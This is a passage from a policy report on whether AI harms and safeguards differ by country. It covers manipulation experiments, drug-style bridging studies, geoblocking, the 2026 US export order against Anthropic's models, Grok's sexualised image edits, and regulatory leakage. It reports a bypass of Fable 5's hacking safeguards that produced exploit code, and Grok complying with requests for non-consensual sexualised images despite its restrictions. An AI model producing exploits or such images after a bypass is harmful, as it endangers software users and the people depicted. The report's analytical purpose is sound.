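The article's main text reports that 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not significant. Only 12 comparisons were possible, however, and the appendix lists 7 as not significant and 5 as significant. The main conclusion still holds, because the British and American samples resembled each other far more than either resembled the Indian one.

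Indian participants were more willing than American and British ones to act in the policy and health experiments, both in principle and with money, although their beliefs strengthened less often. An assessor would therefore have rated India as less exposed than the other two countries if they looked only at strengthened beliefs, but more exposed if they looked only at actions. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their policy views and to donate.

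These comparisons don't show that the AI itself had a different effect in India, because they combine people who chatted with the model and people who read cards. Suppose 40% of Indians sign a petition after reading cards and 46% after a chat, while the British figures are 20% and 26%. The signing rates differ greatly between the countries, but the AI adds six points in both. Researchers would have to compare the gap between chat and cards across countries to find out whether the AI's effect varies.

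The materials differed too. Indians discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while Americans discussed public broadcasting, Medicaid and facial recognition. The policy bonus was ₹180 in India and $3 in the US, and giving it up may not have felt like the same sacrifice. Different topics can't explain every difference in the results, however, because the published health materials contain a single set of supplements, and all eight comparisons with India in that domain were significant.

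Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants were randomly assigned to chat or cards, so that comparison is sound for those who took part. But the differences between countries also reflect who does crowd work in each. Crowd workers in India are probably younger, better educated and more used to the internet than most Indians, while American crowd workers may be closer to the average American.

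The experiments are therefore good evidence against assuming that British or American results apply everywhere, but they can't show how susceptible Indians in general are. No one suffered real harm in them, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, warns that behavior in the study does not necessarily predict behavior in the real world.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, avoided some of these weaknesses. They first recruited nationally representative samples in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o, with 200 people in the US and 100 in each of the other countries. The average rating of how human the chatbot seemed, on a five-point scale, was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany,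 Japan and South Korea.

They then randomly varied how humanlike the chatbot was for 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a human name, an informal tone and a warm manner. Design choices that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower them in another. This is more direct evidence that the same product affects people differently, because the experiment compared versions of the chatbot within each country. However, the results for individual countries are exploratory, and trusting a chatbot more is not in itself a harm.

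Results may not hold in a new country even when they draw on data from many others. *Conditional Values* (2026) used survey answers from 23 countries to predict attitudes to AI in a 24th, and the patterns carried over unevenly.

### How drug regulators use foreign trials

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. If a company has tested a medicine on Americans, Japan's regulator must decide whether the results apply to Japanese patients. Requiring a full set of new trials would waste money and delay treatment, but accepting the foreign results without checking whether they apply could put patients at risk.

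*Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (European Medicines Agency, 1998) sets out ICH E5, the approach the EU, Japan and the United States agreed on for deciding whether to accept foreign clinical data. The agency still lists it as the current version. A regulator first checks whether the foreign data meet its own standards, and then whether they can apply to its own population. If they do both, the company needs no further trials. Otherwise the company supplies only what is missing, and one new trial can sometimes fill both gaps.

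The answer to the second question depends on how sensitive the medicine is to differences between populations. These differences can be intrinsic, such as genes, age and body weight, or extrinsic, such as diet, medical practice and whether patients take their pills as prescribed. A medicine is more likely to be sensitive if a small change in dose has a large effect, if the body breaks it down with an enzyme that varies genetically, or if people are likely to misuse it. A wide range of safe doses makes sensitivity less likely.

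When doubt remains, the company runs a **bridging study**, a limited study in the new region to check whether the foreign results apply there. For a familiar type of drug, measuring an effect on the body, such as a change in blood pressure, may be enough. If doctors in the new region treat the disease differently or don't know that type of drug, the company usually needs a controlled clinical trial.

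If the bridging study gives similar results, the regulator can rely on the foreign trials. If a different dose produces the same balance of benefit and risk, the regulator can often still use the foreign data with the dose adjusted. If the study does not confirm that the medicine is safe and effective, the company has to run more trials.

### Would bridging studies work for AI?

Assessors should decide how much a result depends on the country before they decide how much of the test to repeat. A model's ability to write attack code depends fairly little on the country, so a short check with different locations in the prompt may be enough. Refusal rates vary by language, so retesting them requires new prompts but no new participants. Tests of legal and medical advice need reviewers who know the local rules and services. Manipulation results probably depend on the country most, and retesting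 them requires an experiment with local people.

Bridging is much easier for a model's own behavior than for medicines. ICH E5 suggests about 300 patients to detect a serious side effect that affects 1% of them, since a group that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Sending a model 300 prompts, each with a different country in it, costs little and takes little time. But 1% is a crude limit for a product with hundreds of millions of users. In the worked example from the start of this report, users abroad cause 5 serious harms per million a year. A trial would have to follow about 600,000 of them for a year to have the same chance of seeing one, so only monitoring after release could find harm that rare.

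Bridging studies of people's responses are feasible but can require large samples. Suppose the model raises the share of people who change their minds on a policy from 31% to 49% in one country, and from 31% to 40% in another. Researchers would need nearly 900 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Google DeepMind's policy experiments had about 1,600 participants whose beliefs could flip. They were spread over three groups in each of three countries, which averages fewer than 200 per group.

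The comparison with medicines is weakest on how long a result stays valid. A pill keeps the same composition for decades, while developers replace or update their models every few months. In the kidney study, Qwen3 missed cases of the disease for many countries, while Mistral's results changed substantially only for the United Arab Emirates, where its errors were false alarms. A bridging study of one model may therefore be a poor guide to the next. A medicine also has a few approved uses, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one domain did not predict results in another.

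Bridging studies also solve only part of the geographic problem. Each regulator requests them for its own population, so people may get no study if their country's regulator can't demand one or has no expert to read it. And a study of how Germans respond to a chatbot doesn't measure the risk that a fraudster in another country will use the same model to cheat them.

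## Can a model be made safe in one country only?

A developer can make an online service behave differently in different countries, but only for users whose country it can detect. Two cases from 2026 show how hard this is. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from two of its models, and the company switched them off for Americans too. In January, the social network X restricted the sexualized images that its chatbot Grok could produce, though some of the restrictions applied only where such images are illegal. Two weeks later, reporters in the United States and Britain could still get sexualized images from Grok.

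### How companies tell users apart

Companies can use databases to match the network (IP) address behind each online request to a country. The match is usually right, but it describes the connection, and the person may be somewhere else. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server in another place, so someone in Milan can appear to be in Zurich. Companies can add other checks, but each of these also has gaps.

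| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country the connection seems to come from | Where a VPN user is; anyone's nationality |
| Billing country | Where a bank issued the payment card | Where the cardholder is now; anything about users who don't pay |
| Phone number | That the user can receive a code on a number from that country | Whether the number is the user's own, since people rent them out |
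| Identity document | The nationality of the person who opened the account | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Company records | Where a business customer is incorporated and, with more work, who owns it | Where its employees and customers are |
| License terms | Who has permission to use the model | Whether anyone obeys |

A combination of checks stops people who give up easily. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may not bother to get around a block, though some people always will. The block will barely hinder a hacker who already rents servers abroad. Geoblocking is therefore probably better at reducing harm that many people cause on impulse than harm that a few people plan.

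The checks work less well when another company builds a product on the model. The developer then sees requests from that company's server and has to trust the company to know its own customers.

None of these checks restricts a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. A hosting site can block visitors from certain countries, but anyone who has the file can pass it on. After that, only the license limits who may use the model. Meta's license for Llama 4, released in 2025, does not cover use of the image-reading models by people who live in the EU or companies based there, although they may use products that others build with them. A large European company with a legal department will probably comply, but an anonymous seller of fake nudes has little reason to. Meta would have to identify the seller before it could enforce the license.

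Governments can still put pressure on the businesses around such a model. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) audited sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament and found that one in six of the women were depicted in such material or associated with it. The paper calls for EU rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and to give app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars a duty of care. These measures could make the images harder to sell or find, but they wouldn't affect someone who makes them on a laptop and sends them to friends.

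### The June 2026 order against foreign users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong protection against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had less protection, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

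On June 12, Anthropic received a US government export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models kept running.

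The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, called a "deemed export", so the order could cover a foreign user in Texas. Access can also be indirect. If a company's sales software passed questions to Fable 5, the company might have had to keep its foreign staff from using that software.

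Identity documents are the only check in the table that comes close to what this order required. A block based on network addresses would have admitted a French engineer in Seattle and shut out an American on holiday in Paris. Even document checks would have left errors at this scale. If 100 million of a service's users were foreign nationals and the checks caught 99.9% of them, 100,000 would keep their access, and the order allowed none. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a global shutdown as the path of least resistance for a service that all customers share.

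The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could get past the safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing special. In its tests, every other model could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, leading developers could release almost nothing new. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

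Anthropic's comparison is a good argument that this bypass added little danger, though the company had an interest in the result. It doesn't rule out a worse, undiscovered bypass, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. The government's side is harder to judge because its letter didn't specify the security concern.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from July 1.

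By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and prompt warnings about serious bypasses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

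So an order aimed only at foreigners led to a safeguard that applies to everyone. An American criminal could have exploited the flaw as easily as a foreign one.

The case is weaker evidence that a service can't be divided by nationality at all. Anthropic had no notice. With several months, it might have asked users for passports, though this would have seriously intruded on their privacy and driven customers away. Mythos 5 also shows that a developer can divide its service by nationality when it has only a hundred or so vetted customers. A company can quickly divide its service by a category it already records, such as billing country, but Anthropic didn't record nationality.

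Access to some models still depends on who the customer is. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported in the summer that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

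Foreign governments can be denied access to a model when testing depends on the developer's consent. ITPro reported that Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had left the institute out. The institute's April tests of Claude Mythos Preview had also depended on Anthropic's consent.

### Access rules since November 2026

Anthropic now restricts access to Claude based on who owns a customer as well as where its users are. From November 12, its usage policy bars Claude in regions the company doesn't support. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the ban also covers organizations with their headquarters or legal seat in such a region, and those controlled or majority-owned by people or organizations there. Anthropic calls this a clarification of its existing policy.

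Under this rule, a company in Singapore with a majority owner in an unsupported region can't use Claude, even if all its staff work in Singapore. A VPN doesn't help the company, because the rule no longer depends on its network address. But Anthropic has to find out who the owners are, and owners can hide behind other companies. The rule also doesn't make Claude safer for the people who are allowed to use it.

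Since November 20, OpenAI has required a review of outside services that give people direct access to its models, such as routers, which pass each request to one of several models. These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and look into suspected violations. As EconoTimes reports it, the requirement isn't tied to a region, but it could make regional limits work better because these services can hide where their users are.

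China also wants to limit access to its AI models from abroad, according to *Китай хоче обмежити доступ до своїх ШІ-моделей із-за кордону*, a July 2026 report from Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service (Радіо Свобода). Limits could work for services that Chinese companies host and for models they haven't released yet, but not for weights that people abroad have already downloaded, including the DeepSeek models that attackers run on their own servers.

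### What X blocked, and where

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person, sometimes a child, and have Grok edit it to show them undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. After protests from several governments, X announced new restrictions in mid-January, but press reports disagreed about where they applied. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a worldwide ban on altering photos and a local ban on generating images. The headline of PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* suggests that all the restrictions were local.

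X's own wording, which DW quotes, fits the first account better:

- **Editing.** The Grok account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, and X mentioned no country.
- **Generating.** X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This covered the Grok account and the version of Grok inside X.

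X didn't publish a list of those jurisdictions, but the UK was one of them, according to TechSpot. X didn't mention the separate Grok app and website in either restriction. It also limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers.

The geoblock depends on the user's location, not on where the person in the picture lives. A user in a country without such a law could still generate an image of a woman in Manchester, and people in Manchester could see it. The ban on editing would protect her better if X enforced it everywhere.

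### Did the restrictions work?

They worked poorly at first. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) found that users who didn't pay could still alter photos with an edit button on the image.

Reuters ran the most systematic test. Nine of its reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. In 31 of the 45 requests Grok fulfilled in the first round, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the identical or nearly identical requests they were given.

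The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but Reuters couldn't tell whether X had changed something or the difference was chance. The restrictions did stop Grok's public account on X from producing large numbers of sexualized images.

These numbers don't show whether the geoblock worked, because the published results don't separate British requests from American ones. A reporter based in London got Grok to put a male colleague in a bikini, so a user in Britain could apparently still get such an image by at least one route. It isn't clear whether X's geoblock covered that route, and the reporter was editing a photo, which X had restricted in every country. A proper test would send the same requests to the same version of Grok on the same day, from one country with the geoblock and one without it.

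The problem persisted at least until June, when Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and instructions for getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX estimated the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

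### The missing risk assessment

On January 26 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks before launch and sent the Commission a report, as the Digital Services Act requires for the riskiest new features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wrote that the risks "seem to have materialised" and had exposed people in the EU to serious harm. It has not yet found that X failed to do the assessment.

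Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced by December mentioned Grok as a risk. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. X may have written a separate assessment before launch, but the omission makes it less likely that X took the risk seriously.

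X's risk assessment was supposed to cover the whole EU, but it didn't include the feature that caused the harm. A platform can thus narrow an assessment by leaving out a product as well as a territory.

The Commission's case was still open on December 3, 2026. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, also has an open case, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has not issued a provisional decision. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make British internet providers block the site. But it can't investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny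 of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Even within the UK, then, users can switch from a regulated version of Grok to an unregulated one.

The Philippines and Malaysia had acted faster by blocking Grok altogether, and lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. In the EU, a ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission has not yet enforced the existing ones.

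### Can a court order a worldwide remedy?

If users can get around geoblocking, a court could order a company to remove content everywhere. Courts considered such orders for search engines and social networks before anyone raised the idea for AI models, and three rulings contain most of the arguments.

*Google v CNIL* began when the French data protection authority told Google to apply the "right to be forgotten" to every version of its search engine. Google removed the results only from its European versions and later offered to hide them from anyone who seemed to be searching from the country where the person requesting removal lived. The authority fined it €100,000. In September 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required removal only for searches made in the Union. The court noted that many countries either don't recognize this right or weigh it differently against the public's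 access to information. Google still had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the results, or at least seriously discourage them, so the block could be imperfect.

Nine days later, the same court ruled in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a corrupt oaf and a traitor, along with any copies. The court held that the EU's e-commerce rules didn't prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law.

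The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. In *Google v CNIL*, the court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. EU law neither required nor prohibited a worldwide remedy in these cases, so whether one was available depended largely on national law.

An Australian judge was more skeptical of worldwide removal. After a teenager stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church in April 2024, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, ordered X to remove videos of the attack. X geoblocked them in Australia, but people there could still watch them with a VPN. The statute required "all reasonable steps" to make the material inaccessible to users in Australia, and only worldwide removal would have achieved that completely. But in May 2024 Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order against X. He said it wasn't reasonable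 for an Australian regulator to decide what people in other countries could see, since most of them had no connection with Australia. The regulator dropped the case the following month, before a final judgment.

None of these cases involved an AI model. The objection about other countries' laws would be weaker for child sexual abuse images, which are illegal almost everywhere, than for a picture of an adult in a bikini. It would also be weaker if the victim lived in the country whose court issued the order and the user lived abroad, because the court would then be protecting a resident of its own country.

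An order about a model also affects other countries differently from an order about a video. X can easily hide a video in Australia and still show it elsewhere. If a court ordered a developer to retrain a model so that it no longer undressed people in images, the developer would have to maintain a separate Australian version or change the model for everyone. A filter for Australian users would avoid both, and a judge who reasoned like Kennett would probably accept it as a reasonable step, but it would not stop a user in another country from using the model to undress an Australian woman.

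## Does strict regulation push the risk into other markets?

Some of the risk probably moves to other markets, but nobody has measured how much for AI. The closest evidence comes from American laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. About half of the viewing time that left the sites obeying those laws reappeared on sites that ignored them. Studies of AI show that people look for ways around a ban and that companies sometimes launch products later in Europe, but they don't show that harm moved from one country to another.

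### An argument from environmental economics

If one country makes its steel mills pay for their pollution, steel production may shift to a country that doesn't. Economists call the second country a pollution haven. They have found it hard to show that many factories relocate for this reason, partly because environmental rules usually cost a factory much less than wages, energy and transport.

With greenhouse gases, such a shift hurts the strict country too, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it comes from. Climate economists call the shift carbon leakage and measure it by dividing the rise in emissions abroad by the cut at home. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) describes this ratio as arguably a key parameter in international climate policy. Leakage can occur even if no factory moves, because when one region burns less oil, the world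 price falls and other regions buy more.

Branger and Quirion combined 310 estimates from 25 modeling studies and found that leakage typically ranges from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives an older estimate of 10.5% for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Leakage can be much higher for a small country that acts alone. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimates it at around 70% for a Danish carbon tax. If that tax cut Denmark's emissions by 100 tons, world emissions would fall by only about 30 tons.

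These estimates come from economic models, so they depend on the modelers' assumptions. The systematic review *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* found that modeled rates are typically lower when more of the world's emissions are covered, which fits the high Danish figure. By analogy, an AI rule in one small country should leak more than the same rule across the EU. But the percentages don't carry over to AI, because a user can switch to a foreign website in seconds, whereas moving steel production takes years and a lot of money.

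### How leakage changes the net benefit

The same formula works for harm from AI:

net reduction = reduction at home × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose country A, from the worked example, passes a rule that cuts the harms its own users cause from 80 to 40. If the leakage rate is 25%, 10 additional harms occur elsewhere, so the net reduction is 30. At 100%, 40 additional harms occur elsewhere and the total doesn't change. Above 100%, the total rises, although A's own statistics would still show 40 fewer harms.

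More harm can reappear than disappeared if users end up somewhere more dangerous. The leakage rate is the product of two numbers:

leakage rate = m × r

The leakage rate is m × r, where m is the share of the displaced activity that moves instead of stopping, and r is the harm per use in the new place divided by the harm per use in the old one. If half of the activity moves to services that are three times as harmful, the leakage rate is 150%, and avoiding 40 harms at home causes 60 elsewhere. If half moves to equally harmful services, the rate is 50%. Studies of displacement usually measure only m, so they can't by themselves rule out a rate above 100%.

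A strict rule could lead users to switch to services that ignore it, companies to launch products elsewhere first, or developers to relocate. The evidence that users switch is much better than the evidence for the other two effects.

### Do users switch to services that ignore the rules?

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with substantial adult content to check that visitors were at least 18, and more than 20 other states followed. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked visitors from most of these states. Its biggest competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Their owner is a Czech company, and it was unclear whether a state could successfully sue it.

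*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to estimate how state age-verification laws changed what people searched for. It compared states that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without one, which estimates what would have happened without the law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than in the synthetic control. Searches for the main site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher.

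The 48.1% increase and the 51% decrease are relative to different sites' starting levels, so their ratio, 94%, is not the share of activity that moved from one site to the other. A 48.1% increase on a smaller site is fewer searches than a 51% decrease on a larger one. The preprint version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), also acknowledges that Google reports searches on a relative scale and doesn't separate them by age. The direction of the changes is solid, since it held across 3,200 estimates with different assumptions.

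Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, could measure leakage much more directly. They had browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users, which showed the minutes each device spent on each site even when its owner used a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it hadn't, before and after each closure. The average device had spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites, and one to two months after a closure, that time divided as follows:

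| Where the time went | Minutes a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that had never complied | 2.29 | 49% |
| Compliant sites, apparently through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% |
| From compliant to noncompliant sites | 0.49 | 10% |
| No longer on these adult sites | 0.49 | 10% |

Time on compliant sites fell by 0.98 minutes, and 0.49 of those minutes shifted to noncompliant sites. If "home" means the compliant sites and each minute does equal harm, the leakage rate was about 50%, and the formula gives a net reduction of 0.98 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.49 minutes. The laws would have increased total harm only if a minute on a noncompliant site were more than twice as harmful as a minute on a compliant one.

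Leakage explains only a small part of why the laws achieved so little. Nearly half of the viewing took place on sites that never complied, and people kept up most of their viewing on the compliant sites, probably by using VPNs. A regulator that looked only at the leakage rate would miss both problems.

Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN use from the time people still spent on blocked sites, which may include some other activity, such as reading Pornhub's closure notice. Their panel contained no minors, the people the laws are meant to protect, and it couldn't record private browsing. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing fell further on desktop computers in households with children, so it is unclear whether the laws affect teenagers more or less than adults.

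The study is a reasonable guide to AI services with many free substitutes, such as apps that make fake nudes. It is less useful for the most capable models, because only a few companies offer anything comparable and a user who loses access may not find an equally good replacement. The study also measured displacement between websites, not countries. If a viewer in Texas switched to a Czech-owned site, any harm to that viewer still occurred in Texas.

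### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT?

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. The sudden ban gave researchers a rare chance to see how people react when a country loses a popular AI service.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares Italy with other EU countries around the time of Italy's ban on ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 points on Google's 100-point scale, relative to a synthetic control, and the increase averaged 20.6 points over that week. Use of Tor bridges, which are harder-to-detect entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9.4%.

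The rise in searches faded within days. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people regained access and stopped searching, though some may have given up. Google's scale doesn't measure how many people searched, and a search doesn't mean the person managed to connect.

They also examined the GitHub work of more than 36,000 software developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. The ban had no significant effect on Italian developers' overall output, although they closed slightly fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers produced a little more, perhaps because ChatGPT had been distracting them or giving them faulty code.

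An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), is better known for a more dramatic result, a drop of around 50% in Italian developers' output in the first two business days of the ban. That figure measured only software releases, which are rare, by developers who listed an organization on their profile. The 2024 paper replaces the 2023 version. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the ban, found an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity, so researchers still disagree about how much the ban disrupted work. The study also found more searches for VPNs in Italy.

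This is causal evidence about AI, but it concerns evasion more than displacement. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was using the same product as before, and OpenAI could still collect their data. The privacy risk stayed with Italians and didn't increase in any other country. Neither study measured how many people switched to a different chatbot or whether anyone was harmed.

### Do companies launch products elsewhere first?

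*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 (reported in Markeviciute, July 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

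Most of these models were not the best available at the time. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a widely used capability index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European developers could build applications on the model from the same day as Americans. That delay applied to one product and shouldn't be treated as typical.

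GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law, particularly the rules on training models with personal data, seems to have been the biggest obstacle. Models that handle images, sound or video faced more difficulty than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

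The attributions are tentative, because GovAI had to judge companies' motives from public sources. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for a late product. According to CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, many European policymakers believe companies slow their launches to make a political point. The companies say they are being prudent.

The comparison with the UK gives some support to GovAI's view that regulation causes the delays. The UK has broadly similar data protection law but fewer delays, and GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. The two markets also differ in size and number of languages, which could explain some of the difference in delays.

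A delay can be good or bad for Europeans, depending on the product. Euronews (2025) complains that by the time a product reaches the EU, users elsewhere already have tutorials and established ways of working with it. Defenders of the rules quoted in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) think privacy and safety justify the delays. Europeans may also get a safer product if the company fixes faults that its first users find.

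Launching later in Europe doesn't by itself displace any harm. If a company would have launched in the United States on the same day anyway, a European delay adds no harm there, and the leakage rate is zero however long Europeans wait. A delay would cause leakage if, for example, a company short of computing power used the capacity it saved in Europe to serve more customers elsewhere. GovAI lists computing shortages among the non-regulatory causes of delay, but it didn't study whether companies reassign capacity in this way.

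Delays have also become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that companies delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does, and cites the June export order against Anthropic's models.

### Do developers move to less strict countries?

The evidence is weakest on this question. Euronews reports that European start-ups often cite regulatory compliance, along with financial considerations, as a reason to expand in the United States instead of the EU, but it doesn't identify a developer that relocated because of AI rules. Some may have relocated for that reason, but this would be hard to prove because investors, customers and skilled staff also attract companies to the United States.

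Relocating would do little to free a developer from a law such as the AI Act, which applies to anyone who sells in the European Union. The developer would have to leave the European market to escape the law's requirements, and it could do that without moving its office.

The comparison with pollution havens also fails here. Moving a steel mill moves its pollution, but if an AI developer moved from France to Singapore and kept the same customers and safeguards, nobody's exposure to the model's risks would change.

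Relocation would matter more under a law like country B's in the first section, which counted harm worldwide but applied only to companies headquartered in B. A developer that left B would no longer have to assess harm to anyone, and people in every country could lose protection. A law that counts harm broadly can still be easy to escape if it applies only to companies based in one country.

### May EU companies export systems that the EU bans?

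The AI Act generally allows companies in the EU to sell systems abroad that they could not sell within it. The Act prohibits certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behavior and treats them worse as a result. These prohibitions apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines "placing on the market" as making a system available on the Union market for the first time, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use in the Union. A French company that built a social scoring system and sold it only to a government in Asia would do neither. If the company operated the system itself from France, the ban on use might still apply.

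EU export controls, revised in 2021, can restrict some of these sales by requiring a license for surveillance technology if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Authorities decide case by case, so the controls don't automatically extend the AI Act's bans to foreign customers.

Human rights groups objected to this gap while the EU was still negotiating the Act. Mher Hakobyan, an adviser at Amnesty International, called the position "a flagrant double-standard" in the organization's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*. He pointed out that Chinese surveillance programs aimed at Uyghurs had used systems from companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands. In March 2024, a coalition statement published by EDRi, a network of digital rights organizations, criticized the final Act for letting companies export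 systems that are banned in Europe.

The case for the territorial limit rests mainly on the EU's powers. The Act's first recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the Act's purpose as improving the EU's internal market, and a sale from Lyon to Asia has little to do with that market. A second argument, that other countries should decide for themselves which systems to allow, is weak when the buyer is a government that wants to monitor people who have no say in the purchase.

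According to *Recital 22*, the Act covers foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the Union, both to stop companies from using foreign operations to get around the Act and to protect people located in the Union. The Act therefore bars companies from using banned systems on Europeans from abroad, but it does not prevent European systems from affecting people elsewhere.

A law that allows exports displaces risk only if companies sell more abroad because they have lost customers at home. The sales that Amnesty describes took place before the Act existed, so a European ban can't have caused them. They show that the harm is real and that the Act doesn't prevent it.

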